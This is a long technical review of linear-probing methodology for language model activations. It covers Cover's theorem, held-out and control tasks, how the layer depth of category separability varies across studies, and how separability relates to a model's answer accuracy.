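A probe needs only one good direction, so the 11 noisy directions at layer 10 don't reduce its accuracy, but the silhouette score and the scaled distance include the scatter in every direction. Layer 20 would give a clearer plot, though layer 10 would be better for sorting prompts by category.

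Real layers may often resemble layer 10 in this respect. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) found that broad categories account for only 4–12% of the variance in the activations of 14 models, while variation across contexts of the same token accounts for 79–91%. If two equally common categories accounted for that 4–12%, the distance between their centroids would be 0.4 to 0.7 times the within-class spread. A low silhouette score is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a category.

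### Any labels will do if the prompts are few

Suppose a researcher records activations with 4,096 coordinates and randomly gives each prompt one of two labels. Cover's theorem gives the probability that a flat boundary can still separate the two sets perfectly. Thomas Cover published the theorem in 1965, after setting out the result in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, which credits several earlier proofs.

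The theorem applies to points in general position. In the plane, this means that no three lie on a line. In d dimensions, no d + 1 points lie on the same flat surface. Of the 2ᵖ ways to divide p such points between two categories, the number that a flat boundary can separate is

2 × the sum, over i = 0 to d, of (p − 1 choose i)

For the four corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of 16 labellings. In the two exceptions, diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

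Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points yields two new labellings if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts that point on either side. Otherwise it yields one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension. If C(p, d) is the number of separable labellings of p points in d dimensions, then C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above. Orhan counts only boundaries through the origin. A free offset acts as one more dimension, which is why the thresholds for 4,096 coordinates are multiples of 4,097.

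Dividing the formula by 2ᵖ gives the probability that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin come up heads at most d times. For 4,097 prompts, that means at most 4,096 heads in 4,096 tosses, which is certain, so a boundary exists for every labelling. For 8,194 prompts, it means at most 4,096 heads in 8,193 tosses, and the probability is exactly one half. The proportion of labellings with a boundary falls sharply around that point, from 98.5% for 8,000 prompts to 1.2% for 8,400.

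Most studies of hidden activations use far fewer than 4,097 prompts. When a probe perfectly separates its own 200 training prompts, the result is therefore not evidence about the layer, provided no two prompts have the same activation.

Cover also asked when labelled points determine the category of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that separate the labelled points put it in one category and others put it in the other. With fewer prompts than coordinates, every new point is ambiguous. Even with four prompts for every adjustable number in the probe, about a third of new points are ambiguous when the labels are random. Cover deliberately left out two things that help in practice. Real categories bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between them. Probes trained on small samples can therefore work well, but only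 testing them on new prompts can show whether they do.

### Forty sentences and twenty-one vectors

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) compared 20 conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", with 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". They used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B-PT, whose activations have 2,048 and 1,152 coordinates. With that many coordinates, a boundary could separate 40 sentences however they were labelled. The researchers averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and kept the 15 coordinates per layer that contributed most to the leading principal components. They tested a logistic regression by five-fold cross-validation, training it on 32 sentences and testing it on the other 8 in each fold.

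With 15 coordinates and an offset, the probe has 16 adjustable numbers, so by Cover's theorem it could still perfectly fit half of all labellings of 32 training sentences. However, the reported accuracies come from the test sentences and are too high for luck. In Llama, the probe got 39 of 40 sentences right between layers 12 and 16. In Gemma, it got 34 right at layer 0, and random guessing would do that well only about four times in a million. The researchers chose the 15 coordinates using all 40 sentences, including the test sentences, but they didn't use the labels, so this is a mild leak of test data.

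What the probe detected is less clear. At layer 0, the input layer, no attention block has yet combined the words, so a probe that works there has picked up on vocabulary, not on how the words form an idiom. The probe's accuracy on Gemma fell towards chance in later layers, which the researchers take as a sign that the category becomes harder to read linearly. But their probe used only the 15 coordinates that accounted for the most overall variance, and information about the category may have moved to other coordinates.

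While Gemma's accuracy declined, the distance between its centroids grew, peaking at layer 25. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that the model may still represent the category in a form that a linear probe can't use. Another possible explanation is that the scatter within each category grew faster than the distance, which they did not divide by that scatter. The final normalisation may cause the sharp fall in distance at the final output.

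They also looked for the individual coordinates with the largest Cohen's d, averaged over layers. The best reached 1.94 in Llama and 1.24 in Gemma, which they took as evidence that Llama's representations are much more robust. With 20 sentences per category, the most extreme of 1,152 independent random coordinates would typically reach about 1.2 at a single layer. Each layer adds to the previous layer's activations, so a chance difference can persist through many layers, and chance may account for much of Gemma's figure.

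*When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (Amouhadi, 2026) compares the original Llama-3.1-8B with two versions that Amouhadi fine-tuned, one on tautologies and definitions and the other on the claim that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle. Amouhadi ran seven prompts through each of the three versions and took the last-layer vector at the last token, which gave 21 vectors. LDA on three principal components identified the version with 100% accuracy, with all three vectors of one prompt held out at a time.

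A clean test would recompute the principal components in each validation fold, using only the 18 training vectors. Amouhadi describes computing them from all 21 vectors for a heatmap and does not mention refitting them in each fold. The number of components is a more definite problem, because Amouhadi chose it to maximise the accuracy that the paper reports. Still, neither choice is likely to have produced the result. In three dimensions, a flat boundary can produce only about 0.13% of the possible divisions of 21 points into two groups, so the three versions probably do differ consistently.

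That difference has little to do with how one model organises categories. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it should shift the last layer's activations on every prompt. The two fine-tuned versions were also trained on different numbers of examples (950 and 110), and their learning rates differed by a factor of ten. With only one training run for each version, the vectors are not enough to establish that the contradiction in the training data caused the separation.

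### Which categories become readable first?

A larger study shows that an exact ordering of layers can be fragile. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens recorded residual-stream activations for 215 prompts from 16 task categories in four instruction-tuned models and trained 128 linear probes on them, layer by layer. The probes could detect some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, earlier than others. The models also differed in their late layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B and probe confidence was more concentrated in Llama-8B.

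Bouwens tested how much the preparation of the activations affects the ranking of the 16 categories by the layer at which each becomes readable. The default was z-scoring, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The default ranking had a rank correlation of 0.287 with the ranking from raw activations and 0.101 with the ranking from activations scaled to length one. With 16 items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither figure is distinguishable from no agreement.

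Rescaling the coordinates doesn't change which labellings a flat boundary can separate, because the weights can compensate. But with 215 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many boundaries separate the categories perfectly, and the scaling affects which one training finds. Scaling each activation to length one also discards any information in its length. With only about 13 prompts per category, a single prompt can change a category's accuracy by seven or eight percentage points.

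The number of categories also limits comparisons between models. Bouwens calculates that, with 16 categories, there is an 80% chance of detecting a rank correlation only if its true value is about 0.65 or more. The study could therefore miss moderate agreement between two models' category rankings.

Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable in the early, middle or late layers, and claims no causal mechanism. This broad pattern is compatible with the low rank correlations, because categories that become readable at nearly the same depth can easily swap ranks. The exact order is unreliable, and so is any explanation that depends on it. The claim that spatial navigation becomes readable early would be stronger if it held under all three ways of preparing the activations.

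### Held-out prompts, shuffled labels and control tasks

Testing on held-out prompts reveals when a probe has memorised its training set, but not when it relies on a shortcut that works in both sets. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is about weapons, a probe that only detects weapons will pass the test. The remedy is to hold out a whole topic. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes for a model's preferences between tasks, trained on 11 of 12 topics and tested on the twelfth. The paper also predicts preferences from a separate small model's embedding of the task text, to measure how far a description of the task alone predicts them. The probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B generalised well to new topics.

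Shuffling the labels shows how accurate the whole procedure would be by chance. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, repeats every step, including any choice of coordinates or layers, and records the accuracy. If the real accuracy exceeds nearly all of those from a thousand shuffles, that is evidence that the activations are related to the labels. The relation could still come from a difference in wording rather than from harmfulness.

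In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a harder test for probes that label individual words. In their main example, a probe reads a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

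| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe looks slightly better on the real task, but it can memorise nearly any assignment of tags. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy and makes memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the most popular safeguard at the time but did not reliably help.

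ELMo's first and second layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on remembering which tag usually goes with which word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* criticises control tasks because their ideal solution is pure memorisation, which makes them unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* found that its own method scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst probe tested, although another comparison in the same paper suggested the opposite. One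 problem is that activations contain the identity of the word, so a high control score need not reflect the probe alone. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features.

A similar control for whole prompts would assign a random label to each topic or sentence template. If a probe predicts these labels on new prompts as easily as it predicts harmfulness, it may be using topics or templates to predict harmfulness too.

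### Wording, untrained models and the choice of layer

Researchers can reduce such shortcuts by matching the wording of the two categories. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that the choice of wording still matters even after careful matching. The study examines evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined each with the same task text. Pairing every test version with every ordinary-use version gave 36 differences in means per model.

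Two directions from the same pairing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover a pairing's direction almost exactly, so collecting more tasks would not have revealed that the direction depends on the pairing.

The choice of wording also changed whether separation appeared to rise or fall with model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and separation was +0.94 with one wording for ordinary use and −0.82 with another, although the wording for the test stayed the same. Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël found both signs again with six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. A finding about a category should therefore rest on several wordings, with each result reported. The labelled items used for scoring were also flawed.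 The "test" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still achieved a substantial part of the published scores.

How easily a probe can rely on wording depends on the layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that linear probes identify the input token least accurately in roughly the middle half of the network. *Model Internal Sleuthing (2025)* found, in 16 models, that information about a word's dictionary form is linear in early layers and increasingly nonlinear later, while its inflection, such as the plural, stays linearly readable throughout. A category that a probe reads best in the first few layers is therefore more likely to reflect vocabulary than one it reads best in the middle. *Where meaning lives (2026)* locates psycholinguistic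 features by both raw fit and selectivity, so readers can check whether the best layer depends on the measure.

An untrained copy of the model, with random parameters, provides another baseline. Its layers still pass on a scrambled version of the input tokens, and a probe may read a category from that. Only accuracy above this level can come from training. Hewitt and Liang recommend using this baseline alongside control tasks. They cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that training the probe on a small dataset helps to tell trained models from random ones, since a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise words.

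Finally, picking the layer with the highest accuracy tends to overstate how well that layer separates the categories. If no layer held any information about the categories, accuracies on 40 test prompts would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent layers would reach about 66% on average. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its accuracy on another.

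Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, chose which layer to study using the same data they then analysed. They sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 arithmetic puzzles and grouped them by the logic of the solution. They chose layer 32 based on centroid distances and silhouette scores for the answer tokens. At that layer, the similarity of two answers' activations distinguished pairs with the same logic from other pairs with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Activations averaged over the entire response scored 0.58. This comparison somewhat favours the answers, because the researchers picked the layer for them. The large gap probably does not depend on that choice, since a separate text-embedding model, with no layer to choose, gave 0.95 for answers and 0.57 for responses. The embedding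 model's result also suggests that the answers cluster simply because many responses to a puzzle end in exactly the same text, which is easy to group.

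## At what depth do categories of input become separable?

In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, one study found that scientific fields separate best at the last layer, while another found that properties of everyday objects are clearest between layers 2 and 7. Results for other models vary just as much, and some categories peak in separability at several layers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which token is examined, how separability is measured and what kind of category is studied. A few experiments varied one of these while keeping the others fixed.

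### Scientific fields are clearest near the end

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran abstracts of scientific papers through 11 decoder-only models. The abstracts came from six fields: computer science, electrical engineering and systems science, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each abstract after every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine with a very heavy penalty for errors, and they called the pair separable only if the boundary made no errors.

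The researchers describe no test on held-out abstracts, so by Cover's theorem a perfect fit to a small number of abstracts would not show that the fields differ. They left out economics and quantitative finance for that reason. The remaining pairs of fields each have between 31,324 and 40,000 abstracts. In the widest model, which has 5,120 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate half of all random labellings of 10,242 points but practically none of 31,324. Perfect separation therefore reflects a real difference between the fields' activations.

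Accuracy rose towards the final layers, and no model had its best layer more than two layers from the end.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Average accuracy there | Separable pairs, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3, 24B | 40 | 38 to 40 | 100% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 32 | 32 | 100% | 15 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 28 | 28 | 99.77% | 14 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 42 | 40 | 99.84% | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 48 | 47 | 98.70% | 8 |
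| GPT-2, 124M | 12 | 12 | 96.68% | 0 |

Computer science and electrical engineering were the hardest pair to separate. In Llama-3.2-3B they were the only pair that was not completely separable, and the average of 99.77% across all pairs implies that the boundary still put about 96.5% of their abstracts on the correct side.

Larger models separated more pairs, but they also have wider activations, so the boundary has more adjustable parameters. That flexibility may explain some of the improvement with size, but it can't explain the rise with depth, because all layers of a model have the same width.

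In the Gemma and Mistral models, accuracy rises unevenly, dropping at one layer and recovering at the next. Saglam and colleagues suspect that the attention design causes this. Gemma 2 alternates between local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole text. Separability was higher at the global layers. Mistral uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, and they suggest that this sharing compresses the activations at some layers.

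The researchers say they haven't isolated either cause, and both explanations have problems. Gemma 2's local window is 4,096 tokens, and they cut abstracts off at 750, so even a local layer could attend to an entire abstract. Mistral uses grouped-query attention in every layer, which doesn't explain why layers would alternate. Llama 3.1 uses it too, but they report no sawtooth there.

### Removing words and adding a sentence

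Since fields differ in vocabulary, the boundary might depend on a few technical terms. Saglam and colleagues tested this by masking words in each abstract, starting with those rarest in general English and moving on to more common ones. They tested the final layers of Mistral-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, the only two models that had separated all 15 pairs. At a masking threshold of 10%, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable. Accuracy for the other pairs stayed high up to a threshold of 50–60%.

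These percentages refer to a scale of word frequency, not to the share of words masked. In the researchers' example abstract about reinforcement learning, the 10% threshold removes only the word "Markovity". The boundary between the two fields was evidently fragile, which is unsurprising given that none of the nine other models separated this pair even with no words masked.

At 50% masking, the researchers judged that a reader could no longer tell which field the example came from. They conclude that information about the field is spread over phrasing and sentence structure rather than concentrated in keywords. That may be right, but masking words by their general frequency can leave in words that are common in one field and absent from another, such as the researchers' example of "genome", which appears often in biology but not in physics. Length may also have made the fields easier to separate,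 since mathematics abstracts average 161 tokens and biology abstracts 246, and activations carry information about a token's position.

In a second experiment, Saglam and colleagues kept the text almost constant. They gave instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models thousands of questions from three benchmarks, each question twice, once with an added 15-token sentence telling the model to think step by step and show its reasoning. The two versions became separable at the last token, and accuracy rose to 100% more steeply than it had for the scientific fields. The added sentence came before the question, so both versions ended in the same token, and the difference can only have reached that token through attention.

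The category in this experiment is the presence of one fixed sentence, which is much more uniform than a scientific field. The category also coincides with a response type, because the sentence makes the models reason step by step. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the two groups may separate so well because the instruction narrows the range of likely answers.

They also steered the models on 100 questions without the sentence, adding the difference in means to the last token's activation and reading the answers. The models often began to reason step by step, and Mistral-24B did so more clearly than Llama-3.1-8B. In the published examples, the researchers added the vector at the final layer, after which only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. The vector therefore changed the next-token scores almost directly, so these examples are not evidence that any earlier layer uses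 the category.

### Object properties peak early

Bogdan (2025) used much shorter texts in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*. In the first experiment, Llama-3.2-3B read phrases such as "An apple" for 300 objects. Bogdan chose 20 common features, such as being edible, from those that people had listed for these objects in an earlier study. At each layer, a support vector machine used the activation of the object's own tokens to predict whether the object had a given feature. Bogdan tested it on objects it had not been trained on.

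Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 7, then fell, and rose again in the last few layers. It was not highest at the embedding, even though each text contains only one object. One reason may be that the model splits some words into several tokens and needs a few layers to combine them.

Separability peaked later for categories that depend on more than one word. The relations Bogdan tested were whether an object is likely to be found in a scene, whether two objects are related, and whether an animal would eat a certain food, and they were clearest around layers 8 to 12. In the food test, Bogdan trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by remembering which animals go with which foods. Four-word analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", peaked slightly later, around layers 10 to 15. This order fits the common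 view that layers build up from single words to more abstract content, although the gap between relations and analogies is small.

Bogdan then put about 100 words of filler after the same short texts and read the activation at the last word of the filler. The classifiers still performed well above chance, but their best layers were deeper. When the filler came before the text instead, accuracy hardly changed. The best layer therefore depends on whether the activation is read at the words that carry the category or at a later token, which has to receive the information through attention. Lengthening the passage does not by itself make the best layer deeper.

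The larger Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 layers, had two peaks for relations and analogies, around layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33. The second peak is at roughly the depth where content from before the filler was clearest. Bogdan suggests the model may first process a phrase locally and later combine it with the wider context, but calls this speculation.

In the same Llama model, the amount of this information in the vectors that attention blocks add also alternates between high and low, mostly in layers 40 to 70. The same layers tended to be high across experiments. This pattern resembles the sawtooth in Gemma and Mistral, but Llama does not alternate between local and global attention, so a sawtooth can arise without that design.

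### Word identity starts out clear

Categories based on word identity can be most separable before the first layer. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) examined BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words, and several related models. Each category was one of the 80 most frequent words in a corpus, represented by 50 occurrences of that word.

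It measured manifold capacity, which extends Cover's counting argument from single points to whole categories. Suppose we assign each category at random to one of two groups. Manifold capacity is the number of categories per coordinate at which a flat boundary can separate the two groups for half of these assignments. It is high when each category is compact, varies along few directions and has a centroid that is not strongly correlated with the other centroids.

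When the input included the word, capacity was highest at the embedding and fell steeply with depth. This is expected, because each occurrence of a word starts from almost the same vector, and attention then adds information from different contexts. When the researchers replaced the word with a placeholder and labelled the activation by the word BERT predicted, capacity rose with depth. With the placeholder, BERT had to infer the word from its context by the last layer.

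For parts of speech, a linear classifier trained on 80% of the visible words became more accurate with depth, but one trained on 10% became less accurate. According to the study, the activations as a whole become more tangled in later layers, while different uses of the same word, such as noun and verb, move apart. A classifier with many examples can probably use this separation, whereas one with few examples depends more on word identity, which is clearest in the early layers.

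### Features that disappear and return

A further pattern comes from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. An encoder matrix E turns an activation h into a list of numbers, z = Eh. The top-k version keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. A decoder matrix D then computes Dz, the sum of the remaining directions, each multiplied by its number. Training adjusts both matrices to bring Dz as close as possible to h. Each entry of z is a feature, and is active when it is not zero. Since only a few features can be active at once, many of them respond to something recognisable, such as legal text.

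In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, using the last token of each of 26,074 exam questions from subjects such as physics, law and history. They trained each autoencoder on one layer and then applied it to the others. Features learned in the earliest layers were often active there, rarely active in the middle of the network, and partly active again at the end. For most subjects, the features linked to the subject became almost inactive after the third layer and active again at the last one.

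The model may still represent the subject in the layers between. The autoencoders used k = 1, so each question could activate only one of 512 features. If the middle-layer activations all share a large component, the same few features may activate for every question, whatever its subject. Such a component is plausible, because the activations of layers 4 to 35 resembled one another but differed sharply from those at either end. An autoencoder fitted to layer 2 may just work poorly at layer 20.

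The links between features and subjects are also loose. A language model named each feature from ten examples, and the researchers matched features to subjects by how similar their names were. The features matched to history are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions".

### Why the curves disagree

| Category | Token | Measure | Where clearest |
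|---|---|---|---|
| Field of an abstract | Last token of the text | Boundary fitted anew at each layer | Last few layers |
| Property of an object | The object's own tokens | Boundary fitted anew, tested on new objects | Layers 2 to 7 of 28 |
| The same, followed by filler | Last word of the filler | The same | Deeper |
| Identity of a visible word | The word itself | Manifold capacity | Embedding |
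| Identity of a predicted word | Placeholder | Manifold capacity | Late layers |
| Subject of an exam question | Last token of the text | Features learned at one layer, applied to all | First three layers and last |

The strongest evidence concerns token position, because Bogdan's filler experiment changed the position and kept the category the same. The last token of an abstract is like the last word of the filler. It is often only a full stop, so nearly everything its activation contains about the field must come from earlier words. The token "apple", by contrast, starts with a vector specific to that word.

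The kind of category also seems to matter when researchers read the activation near the relevant words, since properties become separable first, then relations, then analogies. Bouwens, too, found that some task categories become readable earlier than others. A field of science depends on hundreds of words, so it may need more layers than a property of one object, even at the best token. None of these studies measured both categories at matching positions, so it is uncertain how much of the difference comes from the kind of category and how much from the position.

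The choice of measure alone can reverse a trend, as it did for parts of speech in BERT. Saglam and colleagues fitted each boundary to tens of thousands of abstracts, enough to find a useful direction with little variance, while Bogdan's classifiers learned each property from about 250 objects. The fall after layer 7 may therefore be partly because the property becomes harder to learn from a few examples, even if the information is still there. Rerunning the object experiment with training sets of different sizes would test this.

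The studies of exam subjects and scientific fields both used the last token and broad academic categories, and differ mainly in how they measured separability. Saglam and colleagues looked for a new boundary at each layer, while Sawmya and colleagues carried directions from one layer to the next. If a category's direction changes with depth, the first method will still find the category, but the second may miss it.

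### More than one peak

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) searched for multiple peaks in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Henry, an independent researcher, is the sole author. In the second version, from August 2026, Henry retracts several claims from the May version, including the claim that the order of concepts is consistent across models.

Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each of seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. At every layer, Henry divided the distance between the two classes' centroids at the last token by the within-class spread, and looked for peaks across layers. Each peak marks a region that extends to the low points on either side, so the regions together cover the whole network. Each concept had an average of 2.20 regions per model. Causation in OPT-2.7B, which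 has 32 layers, peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23.

The number of regions depends on how small a peak can be and still count. Henry set the threshold for a peak at 0.5% of the curve's maximum and merged peaks if the dip between them was shallower than 3%. In GPT-2 XL, this gives ten regions for the seven concepts. A threshold of 10% gives seven, one for each concept. A check of the weakest regions against chance covered only 5 of 28 base models.

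A dip between two peaks may also reflect only an increase in unrelated variation, because the within-class spread includes scatter in every direction. Bogdan's double peaks are more convincing in this respect because they come from classifier accuracy on held-out texts, but they occurred in only one model.

The strongest peaks in GPT-2 XL range from layer 13 of 48 for negation to layer 45 for credibility. Henry had predicted that the concepts would follow a similar order in other models. Across 29 base models, however, the median rank correlation with the average order was close to zero, at 0.05. This calculation used the region with the highest combined score for each concept, which reflects the region's height, its width and how much the variance concentrates on one component. Using each concept's tallest peak instead raises the correlation to 0.43. Henry's companion study of 17 concepts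 reports a moderate correlation of 0.40. The models may share an order, but the evidence depends on which peak counts as the main one.

Another weakness is that a single language model wrote all the texts, so the curves may reflect that model's idea of each concept. When human raters checked a later set of pairs, they found that the moral valence pairs contrasted good with bad rather than moral content with its absence.

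### Removing a concept at its peak

In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the best place to ablate a concept's direction was after the region, where ablation suppressed the concept most relative to the damage done to the model's other predictions. The direction persisted through all later layers, and ablating it at any of them suppressed the concept about equally, but the damage was lowest in late layers. Henry had wrongly predicted that the middle of the region would be best, as it might be if a peak showed where the model builds a concept. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. These models are newer and also encode position differently, so it is unclear what causes the contrast.

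"Suppress" here refers to reducing separation in the activations, not to changing the model's behaviour. Ablating the difference in means removes the gap between the centroids at that layer by construction, so the informative measure is how much the gap shrinks at later layers. For temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, ablation reduced separation by 46.5% at the early peak and by 77.5% at the later one. In a small test of next-token predictions, ablating the directions affected the output in nearly all models, but ablating them at peaks had no detectable advantage over matched controls.

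Henry's second version reports that none of the seven predictions held up. The remaining finding is descriptive. By this measure, the separation of a concept often rises and falls more than once.

### Does one direction carry a category throughout?

Because each layer adds to a running total, the difference in means changes by addition too. If δ(l) is the difference in means after layer l, then

δ(l) = δ(l−1) + u(l)

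where u(l) is the difference between what the layer adds, on average, to the two categories. If u(l) points along δ(l−1), the gap grows or shrinks but keeps its direction. If u(l) has a perpendicular part, the direction rotates.

Small rotations can add up. If the direction between two categories' centroids turns by 10 degrees at each layer, the directions at neighbouring layers are nearly identical, with a cosine of about 0.98. But after nine layers of turning the same way, the direction is perpendicular to the original. There would then be no gap between the centroids along the original direction, although a newly fitted boundary might separate the categories perfectly.

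Henry found large differences between early and late directions. For concepts with two peaks, the cosine between the directions at the early and late peaks averaged 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with an absolute cosine of around 0.02 for two random directions. The early-late comparison covers only 34 of the 245 combinations of concept and model (seven concepts in 35 models). The 245 combinations average 2.20 regions each, so it must use a subset or a stricter definition of a second peak.

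The early difference between categories can persist in later layers even when the cosine between the early and late directions is low. Suppose the difference in means at an early layer has length 4, and later layers add a perpendicular difference of length 9. The new difference in means has length √(16 + 81) ≈ 9.8, and its cosine with the old one is 4/9.8 ≈ 0.41, yet the means are still 4 apart along the old direction. The same cosine could also arise if later layers cancelled most of the early difference and added a new one. A researcher can distinguish these cases by testing the early layer's boundary on activations from the late layer.

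It's also uncertain whether the direction changes suddenly or gradually. In some models, the cosine between neighbouring layers falls as low as 0.35 at the dip between two peaks, which might suggest a sudden switch to another direction. But Henry's companion study found that dips and rotations do not reliably coincide, and the second version of the paper withdraws the claim of an abrupt transition.

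Another companion study tested whether the direction works better once it has stopped rotating. The direction from the end of a region, applied at the next layer, outperformed the direction at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. When the layers compared were matched for depth, it did so in only 263 of 493, close to an even split. The benefit therefore seems to come from using a deeper layer, whether or not the direction has stopped rotating.

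Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, studied this question without choosing categories in advance. For each model, mainly from the Pythia family, they trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from all layers, so that each feature had the same direction at every layer. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active, since the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add.

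For a given token, however, a feature was often active at only one layer. That layer differed from token to token, so over many tokens the feature was active at several layers. The researchers measured this spread as the variance of the layer number, weighted by the share of the feature's total activation at each layer. The variance is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. It was about a hundred times larger when they pooled tokens than for a single token.

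Part of this may come from the autoencoder. It allowed only 32 active features per activation, so a feature could drop out at the next layer because others had grown larger, even if its direction was still present. It also had 64 times as many features as the activations have coordinates, so it could learn separate features for one concept as its direction changed between layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for these changes by first applying a learned transformation to each layer's activations, but the result stayed much the same. In larger models, where the activations of neighbouring layers are more alike, features were active at more layers.

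If the depth of a feature varies between tokens, a separability curve averaged over hundreds of prompts can hide how a category emerges in each one. A gradual rise from layer 10 to layer 20 might mean that the category emerges slowly in every prompt, or abruptly at layer 10 in some prompts and at layer 20 in others.

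## How does a separated category become an answer?

When given a film review followed by "Sentiment:", Llama2-70B almost never continues with the right label. Across six classification datasets, it produces the expected label for 0.24% of texts, compared with 80.57% when eight labelled examples come before the text. Yet a linear probe on its activations separates the categories nearly as well without the examples as with them. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* that a correct answer requires the activations to be separable by category and also to differ along the direction the unembedding uses to score the labels.

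In-context learning is when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples.

### Why accuracy cannot exceed separability

Let h be the final activation at the last token of the prompt, and let a and b be the unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative". The two tokens get the scores a·h and b·h. If the vocabulary contained nothing else, the model would answer "positive" whenever a·h ≥ b·h, which is the same as

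(a − b)·h ≥ 0

The unembedding therefore acts as a linear classifier, whose boundary passes through the origin and is perpendicular to a − b.

For any direction u, let S(u) be the share of texts whose activations fall on the correct side of the boundary through the origin perpendicular to u. Let S* be the largest value of S(u) over all directions. If the two answer tokens are the only candidates, the model's accuracy is S(a − b), which cannot exceed S*. The rest of the vocabulary can only lower the accuracy, because an activation on the correct side of the boundary still gives a wrong answer if a third token scores highest.

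Accuracy equals S* if the highest-scoring token on every text is one of the two labels and a − b points in the direction that best separates the categories. With more than two labels, comparing them pair by pair gives a similar bound.

The bound is not very informative in practice. Yang and colleagues tested at most 1,000 texts per dataset, and all their models have more than 2,000 coordinates. By Cover's theorem, S* is then practically certain to be 1, which gives an upper bound of 100% on accuracy. The researchers trained a logistic regression on half of the activations and tested it on the other half, rather than computing S*. This is a better measure of whether the category is readable, but it does not give a strict upper limit on the model's accuracy.

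### An example in two dimensions

Suppose two positive reviews have the activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two negative ones have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first coordinate perfectly separates the positive reviews from the negative. If the unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for "positive" and (0, −1) for "negative", the model's choice depends only on the second coordinate. It answers "positive" for (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and "negative" for the other two, so it is right half the time, no better than chance.

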